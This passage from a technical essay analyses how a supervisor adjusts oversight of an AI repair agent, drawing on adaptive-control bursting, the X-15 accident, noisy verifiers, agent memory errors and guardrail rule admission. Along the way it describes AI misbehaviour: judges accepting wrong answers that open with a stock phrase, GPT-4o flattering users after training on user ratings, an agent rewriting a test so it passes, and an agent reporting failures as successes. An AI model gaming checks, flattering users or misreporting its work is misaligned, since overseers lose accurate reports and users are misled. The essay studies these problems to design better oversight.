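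| Back-off, strength 3 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Back-off, strength 6 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

At the highest cost, back-off at strength 3 cut the average number of blocks per episode from 7.6 to 0.3. Strengths 3 and 6 differed by only two successful episodes, so the experiment doesn't establish which strength is best.

Three of the tasks account for nearly all of the improvement at the highest cost. On these tasks, the agent succeeded in 1 of 24 episodes without back-off and in 23 at strength 3. On another task, success fell from 8 out of 8 to 5 out of 8. This drop could be chance, since a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five if the two governors were equally good at that task, but a company that looked only at the average wouldn't notice it. The sixth task scored zero under both governors because no answer matched the expected text. The agent gave an answer in eight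 episodes with back-off and one without, but the saved records don't include the answers, so nobody can check whether they were right.

The Gemini experiment has no runs without a governor. This is a serious gap, because every induced failure requires a rise in intensity and an agent without a governor would have had no induced failures. With back-off, at strength 6 and the highest cost, the governor's mean intensity was 0.19 (0.74 without back-off) and success was close to its best, so switching the governor off might have worked just as well.

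Ziegler did include that comparison for simulated agents with hand-written rules, running each of eight tasks 2,000 times per condition. One agent kept retrying failed actions, and the other acted impulsively.

| | Persistent agent | Impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Governor, no cost | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Highest cost, no back-off | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Highest cost, with back-off | 0.40 | 0.10 |
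| Highest cost, fixed weak governor | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The governor helped the persistent agent a lot when it cost nothing but harmed it at the highest cost. Back-off recovered some of the loss, though success was still less than half of what the governor achieved at no cost.

The fixed weak governor acted at random, with a constant probability set to match how often the governor with back-off acted. For the persistent agent, the rates were 45% and 46%, but the weak governor did no better than having no governor. Acting less often therefore isn't enough to explain the benefit of back-off, and the timing probably matters. Ziegler notes that the two governors may also have differed in their average intensity and in which actions they permitted. Back-off did not help the impulsive agent.

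These results show that a governor can get stuck because of failures it caused, and that backing off can free it. They don't show how often real supervision breaks an agent's work, because Ziegler built that effect into the experiments and chose its formula. The Gemini results also come from one model and six similar tasks, which Ziegler picked with the help of pilot runs. Simpler remedies may work too, such as allowing a few retries before blocking an action, or dropping a failure from the governor's record after a while. Ziegler lists both as comparisons still to be made.

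*The Source of Disturbance Matters* (Ziegler, 2026) used the same squared penalty in an earlier simulation, which had no tasks or language model. As the penalty for tightening increased, the disturbance reaching the simulated system grew at first. At much higher penalties, the controller almost stopped correcting. A company that judged stability by how rarely its controller changed anything could mistake that state for a good one.

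### If the cause labels are wrong

The back-off rule depends on identifying which failures the governor caused. This was easy in Ziegler's experiment because the program that induced the failures also labelled them, but a real supervisor would have to infer the cause.

What wrong labels would do to the rule can be calculated from its formulas, although Ziegler did not test this. Suppose the governor is harmless and induces no failures at all. The agent's calls fail 30% of the time for other reasons, and the supervisor wrongly blames the governor for half of those failures. Then 15% of calls count as induced failures and r settles near 0.15. At strength 3, the probability that the governor acts is 1 − 3 × 0.15, so supervision applies only about 55% of the time. (The exact figure is a few points higher, because r fluctuates and the probability can't fall below zero.)

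This error reduces supervision when the agent is doing badly. If the agent's failure rate rose to 60% and the supervisor still attributed half of the failures to the governor, r would average 0.30. If r stayed at that value, the governor would act 10% of the time, but r fluctuates so much that the governor would act about 30% of the time on average. An agent that failed only 10% of the time would get supervision on about 85% of its steps.

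The opposite mistake brings back the block storm. If the supervisor counts governor-induced failures against the agent, r stays low and the governor keeps blocking.

Setting a minimum for the probability would limit the first kind of error. Ziegler's formula has no minimum, so two blamed failures in quick succession can switch the governor off completely. The running example's minimum of 0.2 would keep some supervision in place, but it would also result in an occasional harmful block.

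The supervisor doesn't have to find the cause of every failure if it can measure how the overall failure rate changes with the amount of supervision. But a controller that is working well may not produce the data needed to measure this.

### Bursting

Adaptive control engineers call this problem bursting. A system runs quietly for a long time, suddenly produces large errors, settles down, and later repeats the cycle. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes bursting among the failures that the field had to explain and fix before engineers could trust adaptive controllers.

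The cause is that quiet operation carries too little information. Suppose a controller is estimating θ in the relationship

output = θ × input + disturbance

The true value of θ is 1, and the disturbance is never larger than 0.01. If the input is also only 0.01, a steady disturbance of 0.01 doubles the output to 0.02. The data then fit θ = 2 perfectly, so the estimate moves to 2. The mistake doesn't show until the input rises to 1, when the controller predicts an output of 2 but gets about 1. That error is about a hundred times as large as the disturbance.

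Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that such bursts can occur with any estimator in a broad class, including those that would always converge to the true value given varied, undisturbed data. The size of the worst burst is roughly the size of the input multiplied by the distance from the true value to the furthest permitted estimate. A smaller disturbance doesn't reduce the worst burst, but operation has to be quieter, and usually for longer, before the estimate becomes equally wrong.

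In a closed loop, a wrong estimate can make the system unstable. The resulting swings are large enough to provide good information, so the estimate improves and the system settles. Once the swings stop, the estimate can wander again. This cycle is called bursting. Unlike the parameter drift described earlier, which can go on indefinitely, bursting can occur even when every estimate stays within a fixed range.

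Tsakalis simulated a controller through repeated cycles. Each cycle had 85 time units with small commands and a small disturbance, then 15 units with a large command and no disturbance. During the 85-unit phase, the controller's estimates moved towards values that would make the undisturbed system unstable. A burst followed when the command grew, and the bursts did not die out over the simulated cycles.

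A dead zone slightly wider than the disturbance made the bursts much smaller, but it also stopped the controller from correcting moderate errors, so the error during the busy phases was larger than it needed to be. Tsakalis also tried narrowing the permitted range as measurements ruled out parts of it. The first burst was about as large as before, but later ones were small, and the error in the busy phases then disappeared. This method needs a reliable bound on the disturbance at every moment. Neither method solves the problem if the true parameters change during a quiet phase, because the change may not show up in the data until the input grows.

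The company's supervisor could have the same difficulty. While u stays close to 0.40 and the agent stays on target, the supervisor can't tell from the log whether checks help, do nothing or do harm. It finds out only when the agent deteriorates and u starts to move, and by then its decisions already depend on the answer.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had a control system that adjusted its own gains, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The system raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The designers intended this to keep the response as fast as stability allowed, and it meant they didn't need to know in advance how well the control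 surfaces would work at every speed and altitude.

The system therefore learned from oscillations that its own gains produced, and it set the gains wrongly when something masked those oscillations or produced similar ones. Slack in the control linkage could mask them when there was little motion. During development, this let the gains drift too high, and the pilot's controls shook once the motion was large enough to take up the slack, much as in bursting. The engineers limited the speed of the servos, the small motors that drive the controls, and made the gains drop faster when shaking began.

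Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could look like oscillation, so the system sometimes lowered a gain when the aircraft needed it to be high. Very large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past the stable limit. NASA reports that this saturation briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

The system also had advantages. It flew 65 times, and pilots liked it best at high altitude and during re-entry, where the air is thin and conditions change quickly. Elsewhere they rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft.

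On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline. Starting a minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights and, later, a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the control system began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

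In all these accounts, the adaptive system became unstable in the dive. According to the 1971 report, this loss of damping and control let the aircraft's motions continue until the forces exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillation itself. They say Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control.

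It is less clear how the electrical disturbance led to the spin, and how far the self-adjusting gains were responsible. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the gains a central role. They simulated the disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The adaptive gains couldn't compensate, and the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spinning dive and developed the oscillation. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and Dydek and colleagues conclude that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely.

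That conclusion is too strong. The simulation shows that such a fault could have produced much of what happened, but it assumes the loss of effectiveness. It also did not reproduce either the excessive wing rocking before the spin or Adams's recovery from the spin.

Barshi and colleagues agree that the design of the adaptive gains allowed a fault to interfere with Adams's control of the aircraft, but they attribute the accident partly to an instrument that showed different information in different modes and to ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. They think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. The accident board had also speculated that Adams was disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

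Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), who used reconstructed flight data, likewise emphasize the design of the pilot's interface and interactions between systems. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, set out to settle the questions that remained almost fifty years later. These studies share most of their authors with the work of Barshi and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm it. There is strong evidence that the self-adjusting system played a part in the final seconds, but much weaker evidence that it caused the spin.

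### Probing the setting

The most direct way to find out what the checks do is to vary them at random. For each repair, the supervisor could toss a coin to choose between u − 0.1 and u + 0.1, without changing the stored value of u. Randomizing matters because the update rule raises u after failures, so a comparison based on the rule's own changes would mix the effect of the checks with that of the bad spells that prompted the changes.

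Suppose the checks are breaking repairs, and each ten-percentage-point increase in u lowers the success rate by five points. With u at 0.40, the agent succeeds on 90% of the repairs with less checking and 80% of those with more. After 100 repairs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.05. The difference of 0.10 is about twice that, which is reasonable evidence that the rule is moving u in the wrong direction.

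Smaller probes disturb the work less but take far longer. If the supervisor varied u by only 0.02 either way, the difference in success would be 0.02, and reaching the same confidence would take about 5,100 repairs instead of 200. Espana and Praly (1993) found a related limit in adaptive control, where intermittent bursts can persist if the command keeps varying but with too little energy.

Tossing a coin for each repair works only if a check affects no other repair. If the checks slow a server that all repairs share, they affect both groups, and the comparison may show no difference. The company would then have to vary u over longer periods, for example by choosing a value at random for each half-day. This test would take longer because each half-day would count as one observation, but it would also show whether the share of overloaded repairs rises with u.

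### Held-out repairs

Probes around the current value of u can't show how the agent would perform without supervision. To measure that, the company needs to hold out a random sample of repairs on which the supervisor never steps in. In Ziegler's simulation, the comparison with no governor showed that the costly governor was worse than none for the persistent agent.

Suppose the company held out 5% of 1,000 repairs, or 50, and the agent succeeded on 90% of these and 75% of the supervised ones. The difference would be more than three standard deviations, so the company could be fairly sure that supervision was doing harm. A difference of five percentage points would be too small to distinguish from chance with only 50 held-out repairs.

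Held-out repairs remove supervision where the agent might do damage, and they break the rule that u never falls below 0.2. The company could limit the risk by running them on a copy of its software and checking the results before using any of them, but the copy may not have the main server's overloads. The held-out repairs also have to be chosen at random. If an engineer held out only the repairs that looked safe, the agent would seem to do better alone only because those repairs were easier.

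The company could also keep u at 0.40 for some repairs, while still supervising them, and let the rule update u for the rest. This would test the slow loop on its own, which Deng's comparison of runs before and after Governor couldn't do. The two X-15s with fixed gains gave NASA a rough version of this comparison, although the pilots' ratings came from different flights and nobody assigned the flights at random.

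### Updating more slowly than acting

The supervisor changes u after every repair, so it makes many more changes before its average, s, shows the effect of the first. With λ = 0.1, s reflects about 65% of a shift in the success rate after ten repairs and 93% after 25. If the supervisor updated u only once every 25 repairs, it would still act on every repair, but each update would be based mostly on outcomes since the previous one.

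At that pace, raising u from 0.40 to 0.80 takes at least 200 repairs instead of eight. Two hundred is about as many as the larger probe needed to detect harmful checks. However, an agent that really has deteriorated also gets extra supervision much later.

Slower updates don't weaken the feedback. Neither λ nor the time between updates appears in the formula for g, so a loop with k = 2 still has no finite solution and only takes longer to reach its limits.

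Smaller steps can reduce the damage if the harm depends on how abruptly the controller tightens. Under Ziegler's formula, a jump in intensity from 0 to 0.75 at the highest cost always causes a failure. Five steps of 0.15 would each cause one with a probability of 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, so the chance of at least one failure would be about 21%. The governor in the experiment couldn't do this, because its intensity moved between fixed levels. The reduction also comes entirely from squaring the rise in intensity, which was a modelling choice. If the harm depended on the total amount of checking, as it does on an overloaded server, smaller steps would only delay the harm.

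A controller may need to back away from danger faster than it moves towards it. The X-15's engineers made the gains drop quickly because the shaking could build up before a slow adjustment took effect. For the supervisor, the safe direction is harder to identify, since less checking relieves the server but leaves the agent less supervised. The supervisor could stop all increases in u as soon as overloads become more common, then wait for the probes before deciding whether to lower u.

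## Which verified outcomes may change the policy

Slower updates and smaller steps limit the harm from a misleading outcome, while an admission rule can keep that outcome out of the update altogether. For the company's supervisor, the policy in use is the current version of the agent working under the current u. The admission rule is the test an outcome must pass before it enters s.

A verified label isn't enough on its own. The rule needs answers to five questions:

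- Who checked the outcome, if anyone besides the agent and the supervisor?
- Can the policy influence the checker? A test is no longer independent if the agent can edit it.
- Does anyone know the cause? A failed repair may be the agent's fault, the server's or the supervisor's.
- Were conditions ordinary?
- Did the outcome come from the version now in use? Suppose the company confirms a repair only after the fault has stayed away for thirty days. If it replaced the agent's model in the meantime, the result describes the old agent.

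The cause is often the hardest of these to establish. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, gives the example of a small device whose image classifier becomes less confident. The cause could be a failing sensor, unfamiliar input, malicious software or an overheated chip.

### Tests, judges and reviewers

A programmatic test, such as a script that triggers the original fault, is quick enough to run after every repair. Many of its errors are false failures, because it accepts only the results its author foresaw. For example, a rule-based program that checks mathematical answers may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematical training data in which over 38% of the answers that such a program had marked wrong were right.

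Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to use such phrases.

Cai and colleagues tested how much these errors matter by training four small language models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six mathematics tests.

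| Source of the reward | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule-based checker, with a model rechecking rejected answers | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| The same rechecks, used to correct for the error rate | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

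All four models did worse with the judge than with the rule-based checker, and Llama ended up worse than it started. When a second model rechecked the answers the checker had rejected, three of the four models still did worse than with the checker alone, probably because the second model accepted some answers that the checker had correctly rejected.

The last row instead uses the rechecks to estimate the false-failure rate b, and the training then allows for it. Suppose the program accepts 200 answers and rejects 100, and a recheck of ten randomly chosen rejected answers finds three that are right. Then about 30 of the 100 rejected answers were probably right. If all 200 accepted answers are right too, b is about 30/230, or 13%.

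The correction gives each recorded success the weight b and each recorded failure the weight b − 1. With b = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer has an 80% chance of being recorded as a success and a 20% chance of being recorded as a failure, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers have a negative average weight, so training makes them less likely, which makes right answers more likely. The correction doesn't require knowing the false-success rate.

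In another test, Cai and colleagues marked 20% of wrong answers as right and either 5% or 45% of right answers as wrong, depending on the format. Training on these labels lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The model reached 31.9% with this correction and 31.2% with the formula that recovers p from the recorded rate. Both corrections assume constant error rates, so they worked well despite a fairly large departure from that assumption. They might work less well if the policy gradually learned which kinds of answers its judge tends to accept.

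An engineer can catch faults that no test anticipated and can often find the cause, but has time to review only so many repairs. People also miss errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that wrong records often get into an agent's memory even when people inspect its work.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

User approval is plentiful and easy to collect, and it comes from someone outside the system. But it measures whether the user liked the result, which the policy can influence without doing the work any better.

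OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

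In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and less detailed OpenAI statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI does not quantify each change's contribution.

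The review before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

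OpenAI had used ratings to help train the model and then to help approve it. If users reward flattery, both the training signal and the trial will favour a model that flatters them, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the model improved. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release over behavioural concerns even when the user trial looks good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is probably harder to win by flattery but is still a form of approval.

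The company in the running example would have the same problem if it counted a repair as successful whenever the user closed the ticket. A user who closes the ticket right after reading a confident message may be approving the message rather than the repair.

### Verification selects

Even a perfect checker can give a misleading average if it checks some kinds of repair more often than others. Suppose half the repairs are easy. The agent succeeds at 95% of them, and the company manages to verify 90%. The other half are hard, with a success rate of 50%, and the company verifies only 20% because checking them takes an engineer most of a day. Out of 2,000 repairs, the record would look like this:

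| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Real successes | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Verified repairs | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Verified successes | 855 | 100 | 955 |

Every label is correct, but the verified outcomes average 955/1,100 = 0.87, while the true success rate is 1,450/2,000 = 0.725. A supervisor that admitted all verified outcomes and no others would calculate a shortfall of 0.03 instead of the actual 0.175.

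Slightly different numbers would hide the problem. If the agent succeeded at 99% of easy repairs, the verified average would be 0.90, exactly on target, while the true rate would be 0.745. The verified average also understates deterioration on the hard repairs. If the agent's success on them fell from 50% to 30%, the true rate would fall by 0.10 but the verified average by less than 0.04.

The correction is to divide each verified outcome by the verification rate for its type. An easy repair then counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 repairs and a hard one as 1/0.2 = 5:

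(855 / 0.9 + 100 / 0.2) / 2,000 = (950 + 500) / 2,000 = 0.725

The supervisor can get the same result by keeping separate averages for easy and hard repairs and weighting each by that group's share of all repairs. Either way, the result is noisier because it depends heavily on the 200 hard outcomes. The 1,100 weighted outcomes are about as informative as 650 equally weighted ones.

This correction fails if the company never verifies hard repairs, because there are no outcomes to weight. It is also unreliable if the company verifies very few of them. If the company verified 1%, each verified repair would count as 100, so ten outcomes would represent a thousand repairs. Chance alone would then move the corrected rate by about 0.08 in either direction.

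A failure that is harder to detect occurs when verification depends on the result. Suppose successful hard repairs often pass a test immediately, while failed ones need an engineer to confirm them. The company might then verify 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The overall verification rate for hard repairs is still 20%, so the weights don't change, but 150 of the 200 verified outcomes are now successes. The corrected rate is therefore 0.85 instead of 0.725, and the company can't detect the mistake from the verified record.

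The surest remedy is to choose some repairs for checking at random, before anyone knows how they turned out. The company then knows the verification rate because it set that rate. Cai and colleagues choose which rejected answers to recheck in this way, but their rechecks can't find wrong answers that the program accepted.

### Wrong experiences in an agent's memory

A misclassified outcome can do more damage if the agent turns it into advice for itself. Many agents store records of past tasks, or rules drawn from them, in a memory and retrieve the relevant ones when a new task arrives. The language model stays the same, so what enters the memory largely determines how the policy changes.

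*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested this with an agent that plans driving manoeuvres. The agent did worse from the start when its memory held its own plans than when the researchers replaced those plans with correct ones. When they added errors to the initial memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even if the agent could store nothing new.

An average can hide such losses, since memory may help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed a particular item from memory, most often a wrong one. When the insights in memory were linked to their evidence, the agent solved 3.2 percentage points more tasks than with the same insights alone, and the share of tasks lost in this way fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some losses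 would happen anyway, because an agent also fails some previously solved tasks when it repeats them without memory.

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can follow a wrong rule, record what it did, and later draw the same wrong rule from that record. The paper compares agents that stored the rules they wrote with agents that used each rule for the current task and then discarded it. Both kinds of agent kept records of their actions. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each kind solved after ten rounds of learning. For comparison, it includes an agent with no memory.

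| | No memory | Rules stored | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Llama gained essentially nothing from memory when it stored its rules, but a great deal when it discarded them. Qwen benefited either way. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing method that prunes and refines its stored rules. It did better than plain rule storage in one of six comparisons and worse in four, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

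The results favour storing what happened over storing conclusions about it. They are weaker evidence that old faulty rules cause new ones, because Wang and colleagues found only an association between the two. Stored rules also leave less room in the prompt for other material, so clutter could account for part of the harm.

The supervisor has a similar problem when an engineer discovers an old labelling error. Suppose the supervisor recorded a failure as a success ten repairs ago. The error's remaining effect on s is only 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035, which is easy to subtract. But the error also affected every update since, and without the limits, u would now be about 0.34 lower than it should be. Correcting s doesn't correct u, so the supervisor needs to keep the individual outcomes in order to replay the updates with the right label.

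### LiSA and the weight of support

Another approach is to record a report but not act on it until enough others agree. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. The guardrail's underlying model never changes. When users report mistakes, a language model turns the reports into general rules, for example that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential roles. The guardrail receives a rule only if the rule has enough support.

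To measure support, LiSA counts the reports for and against each rule. It starts by treating every possible accuracy for the rule, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and updates this belief with the counts. It then takes a cautious estimate, the value that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. If n reports support the rule and none contradict it, this estimate is

0.05^(1 / (n + 1))

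A rule's score is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports, or about seven if there is one contradiction. A plain accuracy score would be 100% whether the rule had one supporting report or fifty.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. At the end of each day the system learned which decisions it had got wrong, but the researchers reversed a share of these corrections at random. The table gives the final F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and needless refusals.

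| | No corrections reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that never learns | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases shown to the guardrail | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules, used without a threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules were more useful than individual cases when the corrections were right, but they lost more when some corrections were wrong, because one bad rule can affect many later decisions. LiSA kept most of the benefit. When 20% of the corrections were reversed, removing LiSA's threshold lowered the score to 0.854, and replacing the cautious estimate with plain accuracy gave a score of 0.883. When no corrections were reversed, the threshold made almost no difference to the average score.

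LiSA's advantage also comes partly from the narrower rules it writes where similar cases need different decisions. One such rule separates routine sharing between coworkers from sharing a client's insurance details. These rules don't have to meet the threshold, because they are meant to mark cases where a general rule may not apply. Without them, the score on correct reports fell from 0.962 to 0.931.

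Unrelated reports can count as support for the same rule. All the mistakes from one day go into a single group, and a new rule starts with every report in the group that supports the same decision, allow or refuse, counted in its favor. Five unrelated reports that the guardrail was too strict could therefore put a new permissive rule over the threshold on its first day.

Such a threshold also filters out random reversals easily, because wrong reports seldom agree with each other. But if many users share the same misunderstanding, their reports will agree and the rule will pass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong. Real users also wouldn't report every mistake, although the simulation assumes they do. Someone whose work the guardrail blocks will probably complain, but an action it wrongly allows may go unnoticed.

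### Rejecting surprises

An admission rule could also reject outcomes that differ too much from what the controller expected. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something like an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. The filter predicts each measurement, then adjusts its estimate to partly close the gap between the predicted and actual measurements, which is called the innovation. Engineers often add a gate, which discards a measurement if its innovation is too large, on the assumption that the sensor has failed.

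*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) adapts this to an agent that answers questions by searching for text. The agent keeps a numerical summary of its reasoning, and the innovation is the distance in meaning between this summary and each retrieved passage. The controller squares the innovation, divides it by its usual size and averages the result over the last three steps. If this average exceeds a level that only 5% of normal readings reach, the controller gives new evidence less weight, tries another way of searching and moves the summary partly back to an earlier state.

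In 120 episodes of 30 steps each, the search tool began returning passages for a different question at step 5. Without the controller, the agent adapted to the wrong passages. As its summary drifted away from the original question, the passages stopped being surprising, and its score crossed the threshold in only 7% of episodes. With the controller, the score crossed the threshold in 79% of episodes, on average about eight steps after the fault began, and the summary stayed much closer to the question. But the score returned to normal in only about three of the detected episodes (3%).

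A low score is also a doubtful sign of recovery, because adapting to the wrong passages can make them less surprising. When the experiment left out the step that gives new evidence less weight, the "recovery" rate rose from 3% to 19%, which the paper attributes to more aggressive adaptation.

The passages in this study were wrong, so the controller was right to distrust them. The experiment can't show what such a controller would do if the question had changed and the surprising passages were the relevant ones. The innovation would be just as large, because it measures disagreement between the prediction and the evidence, whichever is wrong.

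The supervisor would have this problem immediately. With s at 0.90, a success differs from the expected value by 0.10 and a failure by 0.90. The standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.3, so a failure is three standard deviations away. A gate set at two standard deviations would reject every failure and admit every success, so the average would climb towards 1 and u would fall to 0.20.

Applying the gate to blocks of twenty repairs is more reasonable. At a true rate of 0.9, the share of successes in a block has a standard deviation of 0.067, so a gate at two standard deviations rejects blocks with 15 or fewer successes. About 4% of ordinary blocks fall that low. Even twenty successes out of twenty is within two standard deviations, so the gate only rejects blocks with unusually few successes.

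Now suppose the agent's success rate drops to 0.6. The gate rejects 95% of its blocks. The few it admits are those that happened to go well, with an average success rate of 0.82, so the admitted evidence makes the decline look much smaller than it is. If the supervisor keeps comparing new blocks with the old expectation, it will go on rejecting them, much as a TCP sender under Karn's rule could discard every measurement from a slower route.

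A surprising result is still a reason to check. If the agent still succeeded 90% of the time, two low blocks in a row would happen by chance in only about one in 500 pairs. The supervisor could hold such blocks and ask an engineer to verify a few repairs from each. If the labels are right and conditions were ordinary, the blocks should enter the average, however surprising they are.

### Strict and lenient rules

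A strict rule slows learning. If only 5% of repairs pass, the half-life of about seven admitted outcomes becomes about 130 repairs, and the supervisor may keep an outdated u for weeks. With a lenient rule, the supervisor learns quickly but also learns from mislabeled outcomes.

Whether to admit every reported outcome or only checked ones depends largely on how much data there is. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of repairs and reports 90% of its failures as successes. If the company admits all of its reports, the recorded success rate is 0.99, which is 0.09 too high. If it admits only a random 5% that an engineer has checked, the estimate is right on average but noisy. After 200 repairs, that estimate uses ten outcomes and has a standard deviation of about 0.095, so neither method is much better. After 800 repairs, the standard deviation is 0.047, while the error from admitting every report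 is still 0.09. Admitting only checked outcomes is therefore better if the company can wait and the agent doesn't change in the meantime.

This advantage depends on random selection. If the 5% are the repairs that are easiest to check, the strict rule produces a sample that is both too small and biased, and over time the policy may improve mainly on easy work. A similar imbalance can affect tests of a new policy. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales each task's score in such tests by the task's own history so that tasks with large, easy gains don't dominate.

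Lenient admission can work well when the labels are good. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent stores the result of every task, including failures. A small controller learns when to use these records and gradually gives older evidence less weight. The method improved first-attempt success by up to 20.5 percentage points over the strongest competing method, although it didn't lead on every benchmark. Storing failures does less harm here because each record includes a reward that shows whether the task succeeded. If the reward is wrong, the agent may copy a failure.

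Zhao and colleagues' controller also gets no feedback on the options it didn't choose. Lenient admission can't supply that feedback, because those outcomes never happened. The company has to create them, as it does when it varies u at random.

The company should use the same standard for admitting successes and failures, because a stricter standard for successes would bias the average. If the supervisor admitted every failure but only half the successes, an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 would average 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, and u would reach its ceiling in about ten updates. Reducing supervision by mistake is more dangerous than increasing it, so the company should apply extra caution to the change in u. It could, for instance, allow increases straight away but hold any decrease until it has twenty verified outcomes. LiSA similarly allows separate thresholds for permissive and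 restrictive rules, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown that this reliably controls the balance between the two kinds of mistake.

### Six outcomes sorted

The company could adopt a rule under which the supervisor admits an outcome if all five questions have satisfactory answers, holds it if a review could settle a doubtful answer, and excludes it otherwise. The table applies this rule to six repairs.

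| What happened | Recorded as | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test, which the agent can't edit, still fails because the agent changed the wrong file | 0 | Admit | Every answer is satisfactory |
| The agent reports success and nobody else checks | 1 | Exclude | Only the agent has judged the result |
| All tests pass, but the agent rewrote one of them | 1 | Hold | The agent influenced the checker |
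| An engineer confirms that the fault remains, but the agent's login expired while the supervisor was holding a command | 0 | Hold | The supervisor may have caused the failure |
| The repair times out while the server's queue is full | 0 | Exclude | Conditions were not ordinary |
| An engineer confirms a repair that the previous version of the agent made | 1 | Exclude | The result describes a policy no longer in use |

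Starting from s = 0.90 and u = 0.40, a supervisor that admitted all six outcomes in this order would raise u to 0.66. Under the admission rule, it admits only the first, which raises u to 0.445.

The excluded outcomes are still worth keeping. The company should count the timeout in its record of overloads and the older repair in the record of the previous version. It can include the unchecked success in the average if its random audit had already selected that repair and an engineer then confirms the result.

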